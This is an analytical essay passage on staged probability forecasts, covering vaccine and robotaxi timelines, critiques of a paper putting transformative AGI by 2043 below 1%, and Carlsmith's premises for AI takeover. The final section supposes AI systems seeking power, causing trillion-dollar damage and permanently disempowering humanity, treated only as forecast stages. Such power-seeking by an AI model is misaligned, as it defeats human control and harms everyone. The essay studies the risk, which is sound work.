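Experts disagreed about how closely forecasts for a COVID-19 vaccine should follow the historical record. Barney Graham, of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told Holmes (2020) that he had never seen a vaccine take less than about 20 years. He was describing past vaccines, and other experts were more willing to forecast a faster one. Jacobson (2020) reported in April that experts considered 12 to 18 months plausible. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* reports that most of the more than 1,000 virus researchers surveyed in May thought a vaccine likely within 18 months.

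Kane and colleagues asked 28 vaccine experts for the dates of three successive milestones. Kish (2020), in *McGill-CMU Study*, gives their average answers.

| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March/April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
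| The general public can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September/October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021, for adults in the United States |

All three milestones happened before the average "soonest" date, although the experts were already forecasting much less than the usual ten years or more. Their best guesses put authorisation no more than about a month after a successful trial, which is how long it took. Most of their error came from expecting the trial to finish four months later than it did. Their median estimate of the chance that the first large trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked was 40%.

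Members of the public were more pessimistic about that trial, with a median of 55%, but their median dates were within three months of the experts'. They tended to predict later dates than the experts for the early milestones and earlier dates for the late ones.

### Making and distributing the doses

Once a vaccine existed, the next problem was to make billions of doses. Hanney and colleagues had left manufacturing capacity out of their earlier studies of medical research because a lack of it rarely delays a new medicine. During the pandemic, they recognised that it might become the limiting factor. Vijay Samant, who used to run vaccine manufacturing at Merck, told Thompson that the task was "insurmountable". Even packaging the doses would require billions of vials and stoppers when producers were already stretched.

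McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, modeled the whole process using interviews with experts. They gave a 50% chance of approval by the end of April 2021 and an 85% chance by the end of that year. They thought making enough for the world's 50 million medical staff would probably take more than a year after approval, and that there might not be enough for everyone until September 2023. By the end of 2021, people around the world had received about nine billion doses. Manufacturing turned out to be a smaller obstacle than they had expected, by an even wider margin than the trials.

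Distribution remained difficult. At the end of 2021, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. *Lessons from a crisis* notes that Pfizer's vaccine had to travel at around −70°C, which few clinics in poor countries could manage. Countries were also competing for the same supply. Thompson had warned Americans that if China produced a vaccine first, they might have to wait while it protected its own citizens. Poorer countries did have to wait while others protected their own citizens.

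A forecaster could have expected this too. Rich governments paid for trials and factories because the pandemic was doing so much harm in their own countries. That also gave them a reason to buy the first doses for themselves, but much less reason to pay for freezers and nurses elsewhere. Forecasting that a vaccine would exist was therefore very different from forecasting that everyone could get it, and developing the vaccine did less to make it available to everyone than the speed of the trials might suggest.

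### Self-driving cars

The early history of self-driving cars also seemed to justify a large upward revision. In 2004, the American military research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than eight miles. The next year, five finished a 132-mile course. In 2007, six finished a 60-mile test on the streets of a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars.

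Confident forecasts about self-driving cars followed. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In 2016, Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Read narrowly, Brin's forecast was therefore about three years too early, though very few people could take such a ride. Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in 2022. Tesla didn't start a robotaxi service until 2025, in Austin.

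The DARPA races tested whether a vehicle could see the road and steer along it. They didn't include pedestrians, let alone a police officer waving cars through a red light or a mattress falling off a truck. Events like the last two are individually rare, but there are so many kinds that a car on public roads will encounter one fairly often.

Suppose 100 kinds of difficult situation each occur once in 1,000 miles, 10,000 kinds each occur once in a million miles, and a million kinds each occur once in a billion miles. A car that can't handle any of them gets into trouble about once every 9 miles. If engineers solve the 100 most common kinds, this rises to about once every 91 miles, about a tenfold improvement. To reach once every 1,000 miles, they must solve another 10,000. Each further tenfold improvement takes about a hundred times as many solutions as the last, unless they find a method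 that handles many kinds at once.

It also takes longer to find out whether the car is safe. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that a self-driving car does no worse than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, because a car with that rate would have a 5% chance of getting so far by luck. The vaccine trials finished quickly because infections were common. Fatal crashes are too rare for engineers to wait for enough of them, so they have to rely on simulations and lesser accidents.

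Self-driving companies spent billions of dollars on this obstacle without removing it. They didn't know in advance which situations their cars would fail to handle, so they couldn't hire a separate team for each. A vaccine developer, by contrast, could pay to build a factory while the trial was running, because people already knew how to build one.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

The obstacles did eventually shrink. According to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, the company went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later, in ten American cities, seven of them added within the past year. By September 2026, it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). An expansion reported in October in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area was to take less than a week (Lambert,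 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

This is what one would expect if success in the first few cities made later ones easier. Someone who assumed in 2012 that a company had already run driverless taxis in several cities should have thought success in the next ten very likely. It was a mistake to draw a similar conclusion from the races, when nobody had yet dealt with the rare situations.

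Some of those situations still cause trouble. Liberal.gr mentions federal investigations into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and complaints in San Francisco about stalled cars that police officers or firefighters sometimes have to move. The business also has a problem with empty miles, which no race could have revealed. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a record of about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, but Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

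The service is also still small. Waymo had about 3,000 cars at the end of 2025, compared with the million that Musk had predicted Tesla would have in 2020. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, or about 260 million a week, more than 500 times Waymo's 500,000. A forecast that people would be able to take a driverless taxi has come true, but not one that most taxis would be driverless.

### What a forecaster could have known beforehand

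The reason an obstacle is large today is a good guide to whether it will shrink. Companies built vaccine factories late because they didn't want to pay for them before they had a product, and a promising product in a pandemic removes that reason. Hanney and colleagues could identify such delays in June 2020 without knowing whether any vaccine would work. Rare traffic situations were an obstacle because nobody knew how to handle them, and a successful test on an air base didn't change that.

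A forecaster can also check whether clearing the earlier hurdle requires most of what the later one needs. It is hard to imagine a society that can read and simulate a whole brain but has no cheap computers, so Kaufman could safely treat that hurdle as small. But a vehicle can cross a desert without understanding a police officer's gestures. Engineers in 2007 could have listed the things city drivers do that the races didn't test, and a long list would have been a reason not to revise their forecasts very far.

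Even with these checks, forecasts can be far off. In April 2020, a forecaster who knew exactly which steps money could shorten still had to guess whether a messenger RNA vaccine would work in people. Someone who knew in 2012 that rare situations were the main obstacle for self-driving cars couldn't have said whether learning to handle them would take five years or fifty.

These cases also do not show how often obstacles shrink. People remember the Covid-19 vaccines because they came so quickly, and the early forecasts about self-driving cars because they were so far off. Other examples, such as HIV vaccines and one of the many products that arrived roughly on schedule, would give a different impression. To estimate a rate, somebody would have to collect staged forecasts, including the dull ones, before knowing how they turned out, and then record how large each later obstacle was for the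 projects that reached it.

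## The forecast of less than 1% for transformative AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, is a staged forecast whose outcome is not yet known. It multiplies ten probabilities to get 0.4%. Several readers called it an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the fallacy and had tried to avoid it, which makes their exchanges with critics more useful than the argument over Silver's numbers.

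People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for anything from a machine that reasons about as well as a person to one that can do every job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were entering a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, which required the AI to be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They took this to mean under $25 an hour. A system that could do everything but cost $1,000 an hour would not count, and neither would a cheap one that could do all office work but no plumbing. Sanders said he would have given higher probabilities to AI as intelligent as people, or to AI that doubled the world's output.

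Allyn-Feuer worked on AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI and had won prizes in forecasting tournaments. By his own account, Allyn-Feuer wrote in 2016 that unusual situations would keep driverless cars off the market until after 2021, and in June 2020 that messenger RNA vaccines would probably be in wide use by the end of that year. He was right both times, though the obstacles shrank only for the vaccines. But he chose which predictions to list, and admitted that others had turned out worse.

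The table gives the ten hurdles. Each probability assumes success at the hurdles above it.

| Hurdle, to be cleared by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
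| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical hurdles reduce the chance to 1.1%, and the five possible derailments reduce that by about 62%. No single estimate accounts for the result. Even if the running cost were certain to fall below $25 an hour, the overall probability would be only 2.5%.

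### How far the figures were already revised

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders granted that multiplying ten probabilities will nearly always produce a low number. They argued that their estimate was fair because the probabilities were conditional and the hurdles were general enough to cover different routes to AGI. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does, and would already have very cheap and efficient chips. Sanders told one reader that his stand-alone probability for the growth in chip production would have been far below 46%.

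They also revised some figures downwards because they expected such a world to face higher risks of disruptive regulation, war and engineered pandemics, though a lower risk from natural pandemics. These changes show that they had not forgotten to condition.

The forecast depends heavily on whether the technical figures really were conditional. If they had been stand-alone probabilities, and half of the uncertainty about each hurdle had come from a shared cause such as the general pace of progress, the chance of clearing all five would have been about 8% instead of 1.1%, and the final forecast would have been about 3%.

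Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to put in their own probabilities and predicted that they would find it hard to get above 10%. The paper's ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, which gives 0.4% when multiplied by itself ten times. A mean of 79% would give about 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that reaching 10% required unreasonably high probabilities. But someone who thinks most of these hurdles are likely to be overcome together wouldn't find 79% strange, so the invitation is a weaker test than it seems.

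### Hurdles that can make up for one another

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier led a team at OpenAI, found it unclear what the first probability referred to. He thought algorithms and computing power could mostly substitute for each other. He guessed that with enough computing power and patience, researchers in 2013 could have done more or less anything that machine learning did in 2023. If so, algorithms don't have to reach any particular level by 2043.

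He compared the method to a mistake about normal variables, which follow a bell curve and so are equally likely to fall above or below their mean. The sum of five such variables has a 1 in 2 chance of being above its mean. Someone who requires each of the five to be above its own mean gets 1/2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 32, if the variables are independent. That is the correct probability that all five are above their means, but the sum can be above its mean even when some of them are not.

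Suppose, for example, that running costs have to fall by a factor of 10,000. A forecaster expects better algorithms to cut them by a factor of 100 and better chips by another factor of 100. Each is equally likely to do better or worse than expected, so the chance that both do at least as well as expected is 25%. But if algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1,000, chips only have to cut them by a factor of 10. If we count all such combinations and assume that the possible errors are symmetrical in powers of ten, the chance of reaching 10,000 is 50%.

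The authors answered that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, but Christiano correctly replied that this doesn't help. Suppose half of the variance of each of the five normal variables comes from a shared cause. The probability that each is above its mean, given that the earlier ones are, then rises from 50% to 67%, 75%, 80% and 83%, exactly as under Laplace's rule. The product is 1 in 6, but the chance that the sum is above its mean is still 1 in 2. A forecaster could get every conditional probability right and still be too low by a factor of three, because the sum can be above its mean without all five variables being above theirs.

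It is harder to say how much of the forecast this affects. Sanders pointed out that the running-cost figure already averages over a wide range of computing needs, including the possibility that AI is much more efficient than a brain. Christiano conceded this and withdrew part of his criticism, but then wondered what the 60% and 40% estimates before that figure were supposed to add.

A rough calculation suggests that the structure of the forecast could matter as much as any of the numbers in it. The probabilities for algorithms, running costs and chip production are 60%, 16% and 46%, and their product is 4.4%. If we treat them as three independent normal variables with equal spread, and let a surplus in one make up for a shortfall in another, the chance that the total is sufficient is 31%. This raises the final forecast from 0.4% to 2.8%. The calculation overstates the effect, since the 16%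 already allows for some of the substitution and a clever program can't entirely replace a factory.

Christiano had the same complaint about the derailments. He and Sanders agreed that a war between China and Taiwan wouldn't make AGI impossible. It would cause a delay, which would prevent AGI by 2043 only if there wasn't enough time to spare. Christiano therefore read the 70% as a correction to the timeline, and thought the paper should also have corrected for events that speed things up.

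### Taiwan and the assumed world

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gave the clearest example of a figure that the authors had failed to revise. Much of their argument about war concerns Taiwan, whose company TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips. But the war estimate is supposed to assume that the world has already cleared an earlier hurdle, massively increasing its production of chips. In a world with many more factories, probably in more countries, losing Taiwan's would do much less damage.

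Sanders called this a great criticism and said that he and Allyn-Feuer were perhaps too anchored to where factories are today. They had deliberately raised their estimate of the risk of war in the assumed world, because progress towards AGI would give countries more to fight about, but had still assumed that chips would be made where they are today. Evidently, forecasters can know that they should condition on a success, and do so for one of its consequences, yet still overlook others.

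But raising the war figure from 70% to 90% would raise the forecast only from 0.40% to 0.51%. The authors put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40% and the chance of a derailment at 30%, so they assumed that about three in four such wars would derail progress. Sanders explained to another reader why losing TSMC would set progress back several years. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, would have to outbid other customers for space at Samsung, adapt its designs to Samsung's factories, fix early manufacturing faults and then wait for new factories.

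Erich Grunewald, who also commented, thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, especially if it came before about 2030. He also objected to the depression estimate. The paper put the chance of a depression within twenty years at about 10% and counted half of all depressions as derailments. Grunewald would have counted one in ten, because he saw no sign that earlier financial crises had slowed research or the growth of AI models. His figure would raise the chance of avoiding derailment by a depression from 95% to 99%, which would hardly change the overall forecast.

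### Regulation and the time left for derailment

Ngo argued that regulation should also look less likely once the first five hurdles are assumed to be cleared. Strict regulation would slow down both algorithms and chips, so in that case there probably wasn't much of it. For example, if strict regulation has a 30% chance, and the chance of clearing the first five hurdles is 0.3% with it and 1.4% without it, the overall chance of clearing them is 1.1%, as in the forecast. Only 8% of the worlds that clear all five would then have strict regulation.

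The authors had adjusted their estimate in the other direction because powerful AI would alarm people, which makes regulation more likely after a success. Both arguments are sound, since a success is also evidence that regulation hadn't come earlier. Which one applies depends on when the regulation is supposed to happen.

Ngo raised the same question about all five derailments. If the technical hurdles have only a 1.1% chance of being overcome by 2043, any success by then would probably come just before the deadline. Little time would remain for a war or a pandemic, so a 62% chance of derailment looks far too high. By the formula for hard steps given earlier, completing five of them within twenty years would leave an average of 3.3 years before the deadline. A risk that adds up to 62% over twenty years is only 15% over 3.3 years, which would raise the forecast to 0.9%.

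Sanders replied that the derailments can happen before the technical hurdles are cleared. The first five figures together give the chance of reaching transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the other five give the chance that nothing derails a world that would otherwise get there. A pandemic in 2028 can therefore count as a derailment in a world that would have cleared the last technical hurdle in 2042.

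On this reading the multiplication works. It also removes Ngo's evidence about regulation, because assuming that the world would succeed if there were no regulation reveals little about whether regulation will come. Ngo still objected that some of the derailment estimates relied on advanced AI already existing. For example, the paper gave advanced AI as a reason to expect engineered pandemics. Sanders answered that AGI would probably exist for some time before it became cheap and widespread enough to count as transformative. That is consistent, but it makes the condition hard to picture. The world it describes has powerful, expensive AI and is on course for success, but may not yet have met the prerequisites that were just assumed to be met.

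### Rerailing

Ngo's last objection was that the forecast includes events that could derail progress toward transformative AGI but omits events that could put it back on track, which he called "rerailing". He suggested three such events. Countries might race each other to AGI as they once raced to the moon, an expensive superintelligent AI might supply the missing scientific breakthroughs, or rapid economic growth might bring in huge investment. He gave each a 5% chance of rerailing a world that would otherwise not reach transformative AGI by 2043.

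The chance that at least one of three independent events happens is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Ngo rounded the chance of being on track at first to 1% and the chance of then avoiding derailment to 38%, which gives

0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 = 14.2%

That is more than thirty times the authors' figure, and nearly all of it comes from scenarios they had counted as failures. Sanders said they hadn't given these scenarios an explicit probability, and that doing so was very reasonable and produced much higher numbers. This is a large concession, because Sanders had claimed that the forecast left out no alternative routes.

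Ngo raised the main objection to his own calculation. If the paper's technical figures are right, the few worlds on track for 2043 are only just on track, while most others miss it by decades. It is much easier to delay a world that has no time to spare than to get one that is thirty years behind to meet the date. He added that with such a low starting figure, even unlikely events that put a late world back on schedule matter. If each of the three events has a 1% chance, the total is still about 3.3%.

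The paper's probabilities give a rough estimate of how hard a rescue would be, if we assume they still apply in worlds where an earlier hurdle has failed. The average failing world then misses nearly three of the five technical hurdles. Only about 10% of all worlds miss exactly one, and in more than half of those the missing hurdle is the running cost. If the three events could rescue only these near misses, the total would be about 1.8% instead of 14.2%. An arms race might well pay for chip factories, but in most of the worlds that need rescuing it would also have to produce robots, better learning or both.

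Ngo said he cared little about the difference between 1% and 3%. He objected mainly that better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better robots all seemed to him to be aspects of one trend, which would both increase chip production and benefit from it. Someone who divided the problem differently could get a very different answer.

### Running costs since 2023

The forecast has not resolved. It will resolve early if transformative AGI arrives before 2043, and otherwise in 2043. Until then, evidence about individual hurdles can show whether the probabilities assigned to them were reasonable.

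The running-cost figure rests on an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. The paper's estimate for early AGI ranges from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, does about 10¹⁵. A system that needs 10²⁰ would therefore take 100,000 of these chips. At $2 an hour for each, a typical rental price in 2025, it would cost $200,000 an hour, or 8,000 times the $25 limit. A system that needs 10¹⁶ would take ten chips and cost $20 an hour, which is already below the limit.

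So the 16% is mostly a judgement about how efficient AI will be compared with the brain. Christiano found the brain estimate implausible because it seemed to rest on the computation needed to imitate each neuron in fine detail, and he doubted that most of this detail does useful computation. Sanders said he could fairly easily be persuaded to lower the estimate, and that dividing it by 10 or 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That would raise the whole forecast to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

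When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $60 for about 750,000 words of output. At that price, $25 bought more than 300,000 words, far more than anyone can write in an hour. In July 2024, OpenAI charged a hundredth of that price for a smaller and somewhat weaker model. But the hurdle concerns a system that can do nearly any job, and the price of models that can do only some jobs doesn't settle what such a system will cost.

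Driverless cars are a better test because they have to see, predict and act in the physical world. Christiano guessed that driving uses about a tenth of the brain. On that guess, driving would take about 10¹⁶ calculations a second even if AI became a thousand times as efficient as the paper estimates the brain to be. The computers in existing self-driving cars did about 10¹⁴. He thought the authors should be shocked if such a car ever worked. Sanders answered that he would be surprised but not stunned, and put the chance that 10¹⁴ would be enough at something like 10%. In 2023, he thought that amount was only beginning to be enough.

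By September 2026, Waymo was carrying passengers in driverless cars in 14 cities. If the cars' computers are anywhere near Christiano's figure, something that Sanders' reasoning made unlikely has happened, which should count against the brain estimate. Suppose a forecaster had given a 20% chance that the estimate was much too high. If it was, the forecaster thought cars had an 80% chance of driving with so little computing power, and if it wasn't, Sanders' 10%. Seeing the cars succeed would raise the 20% to 67%. The update should be smaller for anyone who thinks driving demands unusually little of a brain, or who gives weight to the remote staff and detailed maps that help the cars.

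### Learning from experience

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that AI would learn faster than people at only 40%, because some skills need slow feedback from the real world. Sanders gave the example of chief executives, whom companies very rarely hire with less than two years' experience, however clever they are. AI can't get that experience just by reading. He also said that self-driving systems had taken far longer to learn to drive than teenagers do.

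Christiano couldn't see why this was a hurdle at all. People learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, so a machine that learned no faster could still finish within twenty. It could also practise in many copies at once, and he thought 10,000 copies would very probably cut the time needed by a factor of ten or more. Another reader added that only one copy has to learn a skill, since the others can reuse what it learned, whereas every new doctor has to go through medical school.

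The history of robotaxis gives both sides some support. In 2018, Sanders gave a 90% chance that people would not be able to buy a self-driving car by 2025, and predicted that taxis would come first and spread slowly from city to city. In 2017, Christiano had expected 10 to 20 American cities to have driverless taxis by mid-2023, but at most one did, and he lost a bet on it. Waymo reached that range about three years later than he expected, a delay that matters little when the deadline is twenty years away. Waymo started slowly and then spread quickly to more cities, roughly as one would expect if learning is slow and copying is quick.

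### Chips, power and robots

The chip hurdle depends on how far the system's running cost falls below $25 an hour. A system that costs barely under $25 an hour, on chips that cost $2 an hour each, uses about twelve chips. To do the work of 100 million people at once, it would need 1.2 billion chips. At 700 watts each, they would consume about 840 gigawatts, or a quarter of all the electricity the world generates. A system a hundred times as efficient would need only 12 million chips and about 8 gigawatts, which would nearly remove the hurdle.

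A single conditional probability of 46% has to average over these cases. Christiano declined to give his own figure because he didn't know how good the algorithms were supposed to be. He needed to know by how much the earlier requirement had been exceeded, which a list of requirements marked only as met or unmet doesn't show.

Chip factories will still take years to build. TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and was making advanced chips there in quantity by the end of 2024. Several rounds of building like this could fit before 2043, but not if the orders come in 2040. The Arizona plant also makes the world slightly less dependent on Taiwan, a change Ngo expected on a larger scale.

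The price of robot bodies has become less of a problem than their abilities. In 2024 the Chinese company Unitree offered a humanoid robot starting at $16,000. A robot at that price would cost $2 an hour if it worked 2,000 hours a year for four years. Nobody has shown that Unitree's robot could last that long in a demanding job or do the job well. Sanders thought existing bodies weren't good enough for most manual work, even with a human controlling them. He pointed out that many people around the world would gladly control robots for $1 an hour, yet companies rarely hired them to do it.

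This argument is clever because it separates the body from the intelligence. It doesn't quite rule out that companies avoided remote control for other reasons, such as connection delays or the cost of supervision. Christiano again thought better AI would lower the requirement. In his view, very capable AI could manage with existing robots, while weak AI would need bodies much better than a human's.

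### Regulation and chosen delays

So far, regulation seems to impose duties more than it blocks development. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't limit how capable a model may be. The AI forecast described earlier gave a legislative pause only a 1.5% chance of passing in the United States before the end of 2026. Neither fact is much evidence about the 2030s. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* predicted that resistance would grow as AI became able to do most people's jobs, and that hasn't been tested yet.

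They gave a separate 10% chance to delays caused by AI itself, for example if a superintelligent but expensive system warned its makers to slow down. One reader wondered whether such delays were just a form of regulation. But developers who became frightened of their own systems could also stop without a law requiring it.

A two-month pause is less than 1% of a twenty-year window, so short pauses barely affect the forecast unless they are repeated or lead to longer ones. Longer delays would matter much more. If the technical hurdles behave like five hard steps, whose chance of completion grows with the fifth power of the time available, losing one year in twenty lowers that chance by 23%, and losing five lowers it by 76%.

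The other possible derailments become less likely to happen by 2043 as time passes without them. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI since June 2023. If the paper's risk estimates were spread evenly over the twenty years, the chance of avoiding all three has risen from 60% to about 65%. This raises the forecast very little, and there are now three fewer years to overcome the technical hurdles.

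### If AI does the research

Sanders thought his biggest disagreement with Christiano was over how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. If AI can do research, then once the first step is achieved, AI can work on the others, so the estimated probabilities of sufficient progress on running costs, robots and chips could all be too low for the same reason.

In Christiano's version, AI doesn't need a body at first. People can do useful research after about twenty years of experience. AI systems might reach that level in two years, because they run perhaps ten times as fast and most of the software and hardware experiments they would learn from could too. They could then work on the robots. He thought the difficulty of physical work, which the paper stressed, only made it more likely that research would be automated first.

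Sanders accepted that AI would speed up research and said that the forecast already allowed for it. He expected the acceleration to continue the trend set by earlier software tools, without a sudden jump. He estimated that OpenAI had about 400 employees. If AI did half of their work, the company would have the equivalent of 800, which would be helpful but not revolutionary. The remaining tasks would then limit the pace of research, as testing did in the earlier example of Amdahl's law. Even if researchers cost nothing, they would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

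He also argued that research is limited by money, so AI that matched a person's ability and cost the same wouldn't speed it up. Companies could already hire millions of clever people who don't work on AI, but they don't. Grunewald replied that AI able to do half of all work cheaply would attract enormous new investment, so the budget wouldn't stay the same. Vaccine factories attracted new money in this way once there was a promising product.

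Christiano also objected to judging AI by the tasks it can't do. He argued that an AI could make a long list of things people are bad at and conclude that the human economy would never grow. When two kinds of worker have different strengths, combining them produces large effects before either kind can do everything. The contest's definition does count the missing tasks, though, and he admitted that he was partly disagreeing with the definition.

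Forecasters who count on AGI to speed up its own development risk circular reasoning. Sanders estimated that training an early AGI might take between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ calculations. If the chips for this don't exist yet, the finished AGI can't help to make them. Only its predecessors can help, meaning narrower AI or AGI too expensive for general use. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on how much of a research project these systems can take over while they are still unreliable at some of it. An AI that writes the program for an experiment saves little time if the experiment is then delayed three months by a lack of chips.

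Sanders's own rough estimate was that if research depends equally on labour and equipment, with diminishing returns to both, making labour four times as productive might not advance research much. In the standard formula economists use for such cases, quadrupling labour with the same equipment only doubles output.

But doubling the pace matters a lot when there is a deadline. The authors forecast a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 and 41% by 2100, and Sanders guessed, without much thought, that the chance by 2053 might be 3%. On these figures, ten more years make it seven or eight times as likely. If AI made research and construction go twice as fast as the authors had assumed, but only in the second half of the twenty years, thirty years' progress would fit in before 2043. By Sanders' guess, the forecast would then be about 3%, with all ten hurdles still in place.

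## Tournaments, surveys and ways of asking

When many people assign their own probabilities to the same list of stages, we can see where they disagree and whether their numbers are consistent. The best-known list comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. In his forecast, each stage that is met brings disaster a step closer.

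### Six premises and three sets of answers

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier premises were true. Twelve reviewers then gave their own estimates, as did a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the superforecasters' answers. The table leaves out two reviewers, one who merged several premises and another who skipped a premise.

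| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Median of ten reviewers | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build safely than to build in an unsafe but attractive form | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 64% | 25% |
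| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 57% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 2.8% | 1% |

Carlsmith warned that the multiple-stage fallacy might affect his estimate. He called his 5% a lower bound because the conclusion could be true even if some premises were false. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and another version that listed what had to go well. But he cautioned that a very short list of premises can hide how many things a conclusion requires. By May 2022, he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

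The fifth premise shows that it can be hard to tell even whether a forecast should go up or down. A trillion dollars of damage would be evidence that people can't control such systems, which makes a complete loss of power more likely. But it would also frighten governments and companies. Carlsmith expected a serious incident to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, which would make that outcome less likely. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought there were many ways for the world to get no useful warning and gave this premise 95%, while the superforecasters gave it 5%.

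The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest came from Nate Soares, who used only three probabilities: 85% for the first premise, 95% for the difficulty of building the AI safely, and 95% for everything after that. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Soares and Kokotajlo had both raised the multiple-stage fallacy as an objection. The other reviewers who gave enough figures to check reported overall estimates close to the product of those figures, so we can't tell from their answers what they would have said if they had judged the overall probability directly.

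### Correlations between people

The LessWrong post that compared a surprised forecaster to a losing trader used these reviews as evidence. Its author calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers to each pair of premises. Six premises make 15 pairs, and 13 of the correlations were positive, so reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others. If each correlation had been equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, 13 or more would have been positive only 0.4% of the time.

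The correlation between different forecasters' estimates for two hurdles doesn't measure how much any one forecaster should revise the second estimate after assuming the first hurdle is cleared. Suppose one forecaster gives both hurdles a 90% chance, another gives both 20%, and each believes the hurdles are independent. Their estimates are perfectly correlated, but neither forecaster would revise the second estimate after success at the first hurdle. Now suppose 100 forecasters all give each hurdle 50%, and all give the second 80% if the first is cleared. They agree that the hurdles are strongly dependent, but their estimates show no correlation because they don't vary.

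Correlation between people does matter to a reader deciding which forecasters to trust. A reader who trusts the first two forecasters equally would give each hurdle a 55% chance of being cleared. If the first hurdle is cleared, the chance that the optimist is right rises from 50% to 82%, and the reader should raise the chance of clearing the second to 77%. The positive correlations therefore partly support the post's argument that each surprise should shift trust towards the people who expected it.

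The post's author told readers to put almost no trust in the 0.4% figure. The 15 correlations aren't independent, because they all come from the same six sets of answers. Even if a result is unlikely to occur by chance, the preferred explanation may still be unlikely. The author also wondered whether they would have included the calculation if it had come out differently.

The treatment of Soares also matters. He hadn't given a separate figure for every premise, so the author filled the gaps by splitting his two 95% estimates into equal parts, which gave him very high figures for five premises. Without him, only ten of the 15 correlations are positive, and 15 fair coin tosses have a 15% chance of giving at least ten heads.

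### The superforecasters' answers

The company Good Judgment recruited the superforecasters. They first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, the product is 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They therefore disagree with Carlsmith almost entirely about what would happen after the early premises came true.

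Failure to revise is a less natural explanation here than for Silver's forecast. People who already give the first three premises 80%, 90% and 58% are assuming a world fairly close to the one they expect, so they have less to revise. But they gave the fourth premise only 25%, so assuming it true should have surprised them, and they still gave the fifth only 5%. They may have failed to account for the surprise, or they may have expected governments to respond strongly to the damage.

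Their overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their median answers. A gap like this can arise even when every forecaster is consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. It may therefore not be the underestimate that critics of staged forecasts predict, though it resembles one. Suppose three people judge two hurdles. One gives 90% and 30%, another 30% and 90%, and the third 30% and 30%. The median for each hurdle is 30%, so the product of the medians is 9%. The three people's own products are 27%, 27% and 9%, and the median of those is 27%.

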